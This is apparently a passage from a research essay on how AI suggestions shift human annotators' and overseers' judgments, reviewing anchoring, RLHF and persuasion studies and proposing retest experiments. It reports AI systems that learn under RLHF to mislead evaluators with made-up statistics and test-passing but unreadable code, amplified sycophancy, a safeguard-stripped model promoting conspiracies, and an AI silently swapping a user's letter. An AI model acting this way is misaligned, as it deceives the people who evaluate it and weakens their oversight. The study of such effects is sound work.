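$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{person}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{person}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{model}}^2}$$

where each $\sigma$ is the typical size of that source's errors. Someone who is typically off by 20 points should give a weight of 0.8 to a model that is typically off by 10. People do seem to lean on a model more when they are unsure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants whose answer differed from an AI's adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had the least confidence in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they had the most. These figures come from only 27 people.

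### Errors on questions with a right answer

The clearest support for the view that the shifts are only noise and bias comes from factual tasks, because a pathologist's move toward a wrong cell count is not plausibly a newly formed preference. Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a participant who had been right without the AI moved to the wrong side when the AI was also wrong. In 29 cases, participants corrected a wrong estimate when the AI was right. Some of these people would have crossed the threshold anyway, since they had made their first estimates weeks earlier.

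In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own answer and a probability that it was right, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. On average, the probability they gave the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%.

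Participants trusted the model too much on some questions and too little on others. When it was wrong, they still moved toward its answer, about half as far as when it was right. The average shift would take someone who started at 50% to 69% for a wrong answer and 82% for a right one. Their overall accuracy still improved from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer.

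People's judgments can therefore shift a lot even though they want the right answer throughout. This doesn't show that the same happens when annotators judge whether an answer is kind or well written.

### Training that exploits evaluators' errors

A fixed bias toward a model's suggestions would be easier to correct than one that grows as developers train the model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

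| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. In one case, the trained reading model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests that evaluators thought to run. Evaluators spent slightly longer on its programs than on the original model's, so laziness doesn't explain the extra errors.

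Both models were small and are now old, and the time limits were tight. The reward for programming also came from automatic tests chosen to resemble the evaluators' habits, not from human ratings. But the evaluators had a clear goal that did not change, so uncertainty about what they wanted cannot explain why they approved more wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

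Later work supports this. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and misleading half-truths. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how a small bias in annotators' choices can become a large one in a model. In the idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

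Suppose 60% of annotators prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it. The standard formula then scores the agreeing answer about 0.4 points higher. If the original model agreed 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 5, the trained model will agree about 46% of the time. The reward model accurately reflects the annotators' mild bias, and training amplifies it.

### Can practice bring out a hidden preference?

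In 1996, the economist Charles Plott proposed that people discover their preferences through experience. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people answer impulsively and erratically in an unfamiliar situation, but practice, feedback and real stakes bring out a preference they already had. On this view, an annotator who follows a model's suggestions would be making a mistake from inexperience.

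The hypothesis has some experimental support. People who own a mug often demand more money to give it up than other people would pay for it. Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that this gap disappeared for mugs when participants received training, paid practice and anonymity. But money alone isn't always enough to remove such effects. Preference reversals persisted when David Grether and Plott tested them with real payments in 1979, and the gap in the noise experiment by Ariely and colleagues lasted through nine paid rounds.

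Practice may make people's answers more stable by creating a preference instead of revealing one. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that people's bids in repeated auctions tended to move toward the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. Similarly, annotators who get feedback from a supervisor may become consistent because they have learned the supervisor's taste. If practice reveals preferences people already have, they should reach the same stable answers even after seeing different prices or getting feedback from different supervisors.

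Experience and incentives have had mixed effects on how much people rely on AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each answer moved toward the AI's. Pathology staff with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five, after adjusting for confidence. However, the least experienced group had only two participants, and experienced staff may have moved less because they were better at estimating cell percentages. Recchia and colleagues found no significant effect from telling people about a possible £6 bonus, but participants would earn it only if an AI that imitated their questioning strategy became much more accurate. Neither study tested whether practice brings out a preference on a matter of taste.

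### Changing the answers but not the goal

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people expressed preferences without changing those people's goals. Participants learned a delivery game in which they lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. They then compared short stretches of driving.

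One can sensibly make such comparisons in at least two ways, by preferring the stretch that earned more points or by preferring the one with better decisions. For example, winning the lottery is better than losing, but buying the ticket may have been a bad decision either way.

Showing participants the points each stretch had earned, or a measure of how good its decisions were, moved their choices toward the corresponding rule, as did training them to use a rule. Changing the question had a smaller effect. Participants who answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" followed the points more closely than those who answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking about "better decision-making" had no statistically significant effect. These last comparisons had only nine people per group.

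The experiments show that answers can shift even when participants know how many points everything is worth. But the researchers supplied those values, so the results are weaker evidence about people's own preferences. A defender of unformed intent could also reply that the original question had no definite answer until someone chose a rule for comparing the paths. Participants knew their goal, but they may not have decided what "prefer" meant.

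### Disagreements between people who know what they like

Annotators can disagree for reasons other than noise or unformed intent. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several annotators had compared the same pairs of model answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better, with at least one having more than a slight preference, on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Strong preferences on both sides were rarer, at 11% and 15% of pairs.

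The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by likely cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length was a factor in 38% of the sampled disagreements from the first dataset and 44% from the second. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers had 356 and 53 words. Annotators can disagree about such a pair because one firmly prefers thorough advice and another firmly prefers brevity. In about a fifth of cases, the request was underspecified. For example, when a user told a model to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server and the other imitated its command line.

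Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24% of the sampled disagreements. Zhang and colleagues plausibly conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the texts and did not have annotators repeat their choices. An annotator who had no view about length and chose at random would also disagree with colleagues on the necklace question.

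If the conclusion is right, the latent-preference model needs a separate preference for each person. If half the annotators would score a long answer 80 and the other half 20, the average of 50 matches no one's preference, and collecting more labels only makes that average more precise. Underspecified requests need a different correction, because an annotator may know which answer fits each interpretation but not which interpretation the user meant.

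### When there is no right answer

Product ratings are a harder test because there is no correct rating. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate four products they might buy for a friend. Participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, in either order. The researchers edited the summaries to describe the same features as either good or bad. On a 5-point scale, a summary moved ratings about 0.9 points in its direction when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after.

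These shifts can happen without any change in what people want from a camera. Someone who values battery life will reasonably rate a camera lower after reading that its battery is poor, even if the claim is false. The latent-preference reading is stronger if preferences are about qualities such as battery life, while opinions of a particular product also depend on beliefs about it. New information can then change the opinion without changing the preference.

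This distinction also helps explain shifts that people endorse afterward. If the charity director always wanted to help children and learned from the draft that tutors were leaving, the director reached the later judgment by applying an old preference to a new fact. Treating the draft's whole influence as bias and going back to the first answer would discard useful information.

Changes in the standards themselves are harder to explain as noise and bias. Some of Shankar and colleagues' participants relaxed a rule about proper nouns after seeing outputs that broke it. One could explain any such change by saying that the person had always wanted the new rule and had stated it badly at first. With only one answer and one suggestion, almost any result fits some combination of a latent preference and a weight on the suggestion. Someone with no view can look like someone who has a latent view but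 gives the suggestion a weight close to 1.

Someone's endorsement of their new answer doesn't settle whether their preference changed either, because people readily defend choices they didn't make when those are swapped for their own. A more informative test would show people both of their answers weeks later, without saying which came after the model's suggestion, and ask which they stand by. None of the studies discussed so far did this.

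### Which remedies work?

If the shifts are noise and bias, the most direct remedy is to record a person's judgment before showing them the model's, so that the model can't influence it. But the model can still influence their later judgments. Recchia and colleagues' participants all committed to an answer before talking to the model, and they still moved a long way toward its answer.

Showing the AI's output later can weaken its influence. Product summaries, for example, had less effect when people read them after the reviews. This doesn't seem to be only because the summaries added little to the reviews, since the reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second.

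Repeating items and pooling labels reduce random error but don't remove the bias from a suggestion. In the example with a latent score of 40 and a suggestion of 80, averaging 100 independent answers would reduce the random error from 10 points to 1, but the average would still be 56 rather than 40. Pooling is a particular problem when annotators see the same suggestions. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research that found annotators' errors are more systematic when they correct a machine's labels than when they work alone.

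Training can allow for some errors if developers know what kind they are. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, prove that ordinary reward training would recover an annotator's preferences exactly, given unlimited data, if the annotator's choices follow the standard formula. They also warn that a wrong assumption about how annotators choose can produce a badly trained model. For labels that flip at random with a known probability $s$, developers can reverse the effect. If a share $p'$ of the recorded labels favor answer A, the share before flipping was

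$$p = \frac{p' - s}{1 - 2s}$$

In the earlier example with a flip rate of 20%, this turns the recorded 65% back into the original 75%.

This correction doesn't work for a bias toward suggested answers, because that bias flips labels in one direction. A developer could attach a recommendation to a randomly chosen answer in each pair and estimate how much it raises the chance that annotators choose that answer. The developer could then subtract this effect from the score gap during training. But the effect probably varies from item to item, since people rely on AI more when they are unsure.

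Other corrections target the reward model. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep RLHF from making a model more sycophantic. Liu and colleagues describe methods that lower the reward where its estimate is least reliable. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, which made them better at recognizing pairs of answers that annotators disagree about. These methods limit how the shift in people's answers affects the trained model, but they don't reduce the shift itself.

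Helping people check a model's answers has had mixed results. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They moved toward its preferred answer about a third less than the other half did, measured in log-odds, and were more often right when the model was wrong. But their overall accuracy was not significantly better (73% compared with 69%), and their stated probabilities were less accurate. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its answers gave no overall advantage.

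More time may slightly reduce an AI's influence. The fitted weight on the AI's estimate was 0.48 when the pathology staff had only ten seconds per image and 0.41 when they had no limit. Warnings about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its influence, and small bonuses made no clear difference to annotators checking emissions figures.

Recording people's answers before they see a model's output is therefore the best-supported option, but it works poorly when they can't judge the work unaided. Recchia and colleagues' participants were barely better than chance before they consulted GPT-3.5, so a dataset of their first answers would be free of the model's influence but wrong nearly half the time. If developers kept the answers from before and after, they could use the first to measure the shift and send the items where the two differ to someone with the expertise or time to check them.

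## Which experiments could tell the two readings apart?

An immediate shift fits both readings equally well. Suppose annotators rate how harmful a text is on a 100-point scale. The average rating is 50 among those who see no suggestion, 62 among those who see a model's suggestion of 80, and 38 among those who see a suggestion of 20. The weighted formula fits these averages with a latent preference of 50 and a pull of 0.4, since 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62 and 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38.

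But the annotators might have had no view of the text and formed one on the spot. If the suggestion supplied 40% of what they considered, and the other 60% was the same as what leads unexposed annotators to average 50, the averages would again be 62 and 38. Recruiting more annotators wouldn't tell the two explanations apart, because both predict the same averages while the suggestion is on the screen.

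### Asking again weeks later

The two readings predict different results if the same annotators rate the text again a month later without the suggestion. If the suggestion only biased their answers temporarily, both groups' ratings should return to 50, and each annotator should go back to ranking texts as they did before. If the annotators formed a preference during exposure, the groups' ratings should still differ. Their answers should also be steadier than before exposure, because they now have a preference to report.

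A lasting gap could also mean that the suggestion replaced a preference people already had. Researchers would therefore need to measure how steady people's answers are by asking everyone twice before exposure and twice afterward.

| Answers before exposure | Answers a month later | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Back to the earlier ranking | Temporary bias |
| Steady | Groups still apart | An existing preference changed |
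| Unsteady | Groups still apart, answers steadier | A preference formed during exposure |
| Unsteady | Both groups near 50, answers still unsteady | No lasting view before or after |

The experiment needs a control group that answers on the same schedule but never sees a suggestion, because judgments drift over time even without suggestions. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, scientists rated an AI's second-wave ideas 0.29 points higher than its first-wave ideas. Their ratings of an unchanged, human-written idea rose by 0.44 points over the same period, and the AI's apparent gain disappeared after the researchers corrected for this drift.

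### Random prices after eight weeks

The closest existing test used random prices instead of model outputs. In *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, Yoon and Fong (2019) asked people whether they would buy various products at a random price, then asked for the most they would pay. Among the 150 students who completed the first study, a $10 higher random price raised that maximum by $2.40 immediately and by $1.20 four or eight weeks later. In two larger online studies, the effect fell from just over $3 to between $1 and $1.50 within a week. If suggestions worked the same way, the groups in the invented example would average about 56 and 44 a month later, between the two predictions.

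Participants could have been repeating offers they remembered. To check this, Yoon and Fong had some people in the second study say whether they would buy at the random price but make no offer until a week later. The price affected their offers about as much as it affected other participants' second offers. However, they may still have been trying to be consistent with their earlier answer about the random price.

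The third study included people who saw no random price. Compared with them, people who saw a low price offered about $18 less at first and $13 less a week later. A high price raised offers by about $5 at first, but this effect was gone a week later. People who saw a low price also changed their offers over the week by about $4 less than people who saw no price. High prices therefore seem to have biased offers temporarily, while low prices seem to have left people with a lasting and apparently steadier valuation.

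People who saw low prices may, though, seem steadier only because their offers were smaller. If everyone's offers typically vary by 20%, a $15 offer will change by $3 and a $33 offer by $6.60. Comparing percentage changes would show whether the people who saw low prices had more settled valuations.

### Retests after talking to a chatbot

Teng and colleagues asked participants for moral ratings again 14 to 16 days after the chatbot had argued for leniency or strictness. Neither shift had faded. The ratings the chatbot had argued down averaged 7.0 right after the conversation and 6.8 at the retest, and those it had argued up averaged 4.4 and then 4.7.

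A delayed third rating doesn't rule out regression to the mean, even if the change appears to last, because the second and third ratings are both compared with the same unusually high or low first rating. The direction in which the chatbot argues should be chosen randomly rather than based on the first rating.

The moral shift was also narrow, since the chatbot's overall effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the offender had disappeared by the retest. Ghafouri and colleagues count agreement with related attitudes as one sign of a genuine preference, along with stability over time, robustness to rewording and the ability to predict behavior. But the chatbot had instructions to change only the immorality ratings, and people can reasonably change their minds about how wrong an act is without wanting a different punishment.

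Shifts in political attitudes have mostly faded, as Hackenburg and colleagues found for opinions on policy. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats who spent five minutes discussing with a chatbot how Republicans think about environmental policy felt warmer toward Republicans, but most of this effect was gone within a week. The remainder was concentrated among the more extreme partisans. They probably already had the firmest views, so a lasting shift isn't a reliable sign that someone had no view beforehand. They may also have had more room to become warmer.

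### Separating learning from bias

People who change their minds because they learned something should still give a different answer a month later, so researchers need a comparison group that gets the same information without the suggestion. Suppose answers average 50 with no added information, 57 when people see two facts about how someone could misuse the text, and 62 when they see those facts and a suggested answer of 80. The facts account for 7 of the 12 points and the suggested number for 5. If both groups average 57 a month later, only the effect of the facts has lasted. If the group that saw the number still averages 62 and the other group still averages 57, the suggestion also had a lasting effect.

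*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) used a similar design. Participants discussed a misconception with an AI, read a textbook, or had a neutral chat with an AI. The researchers retested them after 10 days and two months. But a textbook may differ from a conversation in content as well as presentation. A closer comparison would present the facts from the conversations as a list, as one of the writing-assistant experiments did with the AI's arguments.

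Researchers could then show each group the case for the other side. If people weigh all the evidence regardless of order, both groups should end up with similar ratings. If their answers follow whatever they saw last, the difference between the groups should reverse. If the first exposure formed a preference that affects how people take in later arguments, the original difference should remain.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used part of this design. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed, was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Belief started at about 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. A second conversation then corrected the false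 claims made to the first group, and their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

These participants could clearly still change their beliefs after the first conversation. But they were corrected in the same session and learned that the AI had misled them, which is a stronger reason to reconsider than an opposing argument. Also, no one heard the two sides in the reverse order.

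In two further studies, Costello and colleagues compared the standard GPT-4o with a version instructed to use only accurate claims. The instruction cut the rise in belief when the model argued for the theories from 11.9 points to 4.6. The fall in belief when it argued against them hardly changed, at 12.9 and 11.0 points. Much of the rise therefore seems to have depended on misleading claims. A similar comparison could help show how much of a shift in annotators' preferences is informed change.

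A balanced comparison group is useful even without a retest. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% after a balanced one and 33% after one that agreed. The study had only 83 participants and no group that skipped the discussion, so it can't show how many of the 31% would have answered differently without one.

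### Correcting for unreliable answers

To check whether people return to their earlier rankings, researchers have to allow for noise. They can measure how well two sets of ratings match with a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Noisy ratings won't correlate perfectly even if nobody's preferences have changed. The usual correction uses each set's reliability, which is the correlation between two rounds of ratings made under the same conditions:

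$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{before}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{after}}}}$$

Suppose ratings made before exposure correlate at 0.49 with ratings made a month after it, and both sets have a reliability of 0.7. The corrected correlation is 0.49 / √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.70. If preferences had stayed the same, the observed correlation would have been about 0.7 and the corrected one about 1. Noise therefore explains the drop from 1 to 0.7, and a real change in how people rank the texts explains the rest of the drop, to 0.49.

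This conclusion depends heavily on the reliabilities. If they were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the corrected correlation would be 0.98, and the same data would show almost no change in preferences. A reliability of 0.7 estimated from 100 pairs of ratings has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.79. The corrected correlation would be 0.84 if both true reliabilities were at the bottom of this range and 0.62 if both were at the top. If people remember and repeat their earlier answers, the estimated reliability will also be too high and the correction too small.

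Correlations also can't detect a shift that is the same for everyone. If every annotator rated every text 12 points higher after exposure, the new ratings would still correlate perfectly with the earlier ones. Researchers therefore need to report the group averages as well. They also need to report the reliability of the ratings before and after exposure separately, since a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 would be evidence that preferences had formed.

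### Further tests

Several other comparisons could help, though most would be weak evidence on their own.

| Test | Prediction if people already had a preference | Prediction if exposure formed it |
|---|---|---|
| Offer "I have no view" before exposure | Few choose it | Many choose it, and they shift most |
| Compare taste with questions that have right answers | Shifts fade equally when people were equally unsure | Shifts on matters of taste last longer |
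| Have people write their criteria in advance | The criteria predict their later judgments | Opposite suggestions lead to different criteria |
| Pay for accuracy, or make choices count | The shift shrinks | The shift stays |
| Compare experts with novices | Both return to their earlier rankings | Novices stay apart more than experts |
| Show people both of their judgments later | They choose the one made without the suggestion | They choose the one made after it |

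Researchers have to offer annotators the "no view" option before showing them the model's output. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about obscure visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. In their first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask an AI that was nearly always wrong. In another experiment, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. If annotators behave similarly, hardly any will choose "no view" when the option comes only after the output.

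Experiments could compare shifts on matters of taste with shifts on questions that have right answers, where a lasting shift can't be a newly formed taste. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, for instance, participants carried the AI's bias over to new faces. A lasting shift on a matter of taste would suggest that a preference had formed only if it lasted longer than shifts like this one among people who were equally unsure beforehand.

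For a more direct check, researchers could have annotators write down their criteria. Someone who has seen no suggestions could then apply an annotator's criteria to the texts, and researchers could see how well the resulting scores predict the annotator's own ratings a month later. Half the annotators should write no criteria, because writing them may create a preference. Poor predictions would be hard to interpret, since people may have clear preferences that they can't put into words.

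If payment fails to remove a shift on a matter of taste, that is only weak evidence that a preference has formed, because payment often fails to remove bias on factual questions too. In a later experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. The incentive led participants with access to AI to ask for its advice less often and raised their share of correct answers from 11% to 16%, still below the 27% that paid participants achieved without AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus equal to an hour's pay neither made raters significantly more accurate nor reduced their over-reliance on AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that one kind of incentive reduced over-reliance, while another led people to pursue the reward at the expense of good decisions.

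Researchers also can't pay participants for accuracy on matters of taste, because there is no correct answer. They could instead give choices real consequences, for example by having participants use the assistant they prefer for a month. But when Yoon and Fong gave some participants a 3% chance of having to buy an item on the terms they had stated, the random prices affected them about as much as they affected participants whose answers were hypothetical.

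Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing whether experts are less influenced by a model's labels than crowdworkers are. A smaller immediate shift among experts would fit both readings, because experts are more likely to have a view already and are better at spotting mistakes. A delayed retest would be more informative, especially if experts returned to their earlier rankings while novices didn't.

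People sometimes endorse answers they never gave, so researchers who show people their earlier and later judgments should occasionally add a decoy, a judgment the person didn't make. If people choose decoys about as often as their own later judgments, their endorsement means little. Informed people would also choose their later judgment, so this test works best after both groups have seen the facts from both sides.

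### Estimating a share for each type of task

The experiment might not favor either reading overall, because some people may have a view of a text while others don't. Suppose the groups average 56 and 44 after a month. Everyone might have kept half of the original shift, or 20% of annotators might have had no view and adopted the suggested 80 for good, while the rest went back to an average of 50 (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 56). If people without a view moved only halfway to the suggestion, they would have to make up 40% of annotators to produce the same average.

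Group averages can't distinguish these cases, but having each person rate many texts repeatedly could. Researchers could check whether the lasting shifts come mostly from texts that a person had earlier rated inconsistently. They could then estimate, for each type of task, the share of judgments that had no settled view behind them. For example, it might be 5% for factual accuracy and 40% for tone.

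Two studies show signs of such a mixture. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, some people seemed to change how they decided and others to vary at random. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots argued for higher or lower spending. People with less rigid political commitments seemed more responsive, while those with strong views more often resisted or moved the other way.

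People who lack a view may be hard to identify in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little of their inconsistency. The same person may also have firm views on privacy and none on how formal a reply should be, so any estimate of how often people lack a view should count judgments rather than people.

### Testing overseers of long agent tasks

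Annotators can label an existing text before they see the model's answer, as in *WhoSaidIt*. But when an AI agent writes a report or builds software, the overseer has nothing to judge until the agent has produced something. Researchers would instead have to record what the overseer wants and which faults would make the work unacceptable. They would have to do this before the agent sends its first message, because its plans and clarifying questions could already influence the overseer.

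In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), an AI replaced a cancellation letter with one asking for a suspension, and 45 of the 60 participants in that condition sent the replacement. The researchers asked for participants' final intent only after they had sent a letter, so we can't tell whether those 45 missed the change, went along with it or had come to want a suspension.

For the tutoring charity, researchers could have an agent write two equally good first drafts, one focused on cost and the other on keeping tutors, and randomly assign each overseer one to read. Overseers would rank short descriptions of possible final reports twice before reading the draft, and twice more a month later without the draft in front of them. The descriptions could also suggest new goals, so another group should begin by stating what they want in their own words.

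Researchers could also plant the same errors, such as an invented figure, in both drafts, so that the open-ended task would include some questions with right answers. An overseer who rejects invented figures both before and after seeing the draft, but approves one in it, has made a mistake. Researchers could compare how often this happens with how much the draft changes what overseers want the report to be about.

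Such a study would be expensive, because it would need about 2,400 sessions for a single kind of task. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 45 overseers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a lasting gap between average ratings of 56 and 44. Detecting a difference in steadiness would take about 160 per group to distinguish a reliability of 0.7 from one of 0.5. The total assumes three groups of 160, one for each of the two drafts and one that reads neither, with five sessions per overseer.
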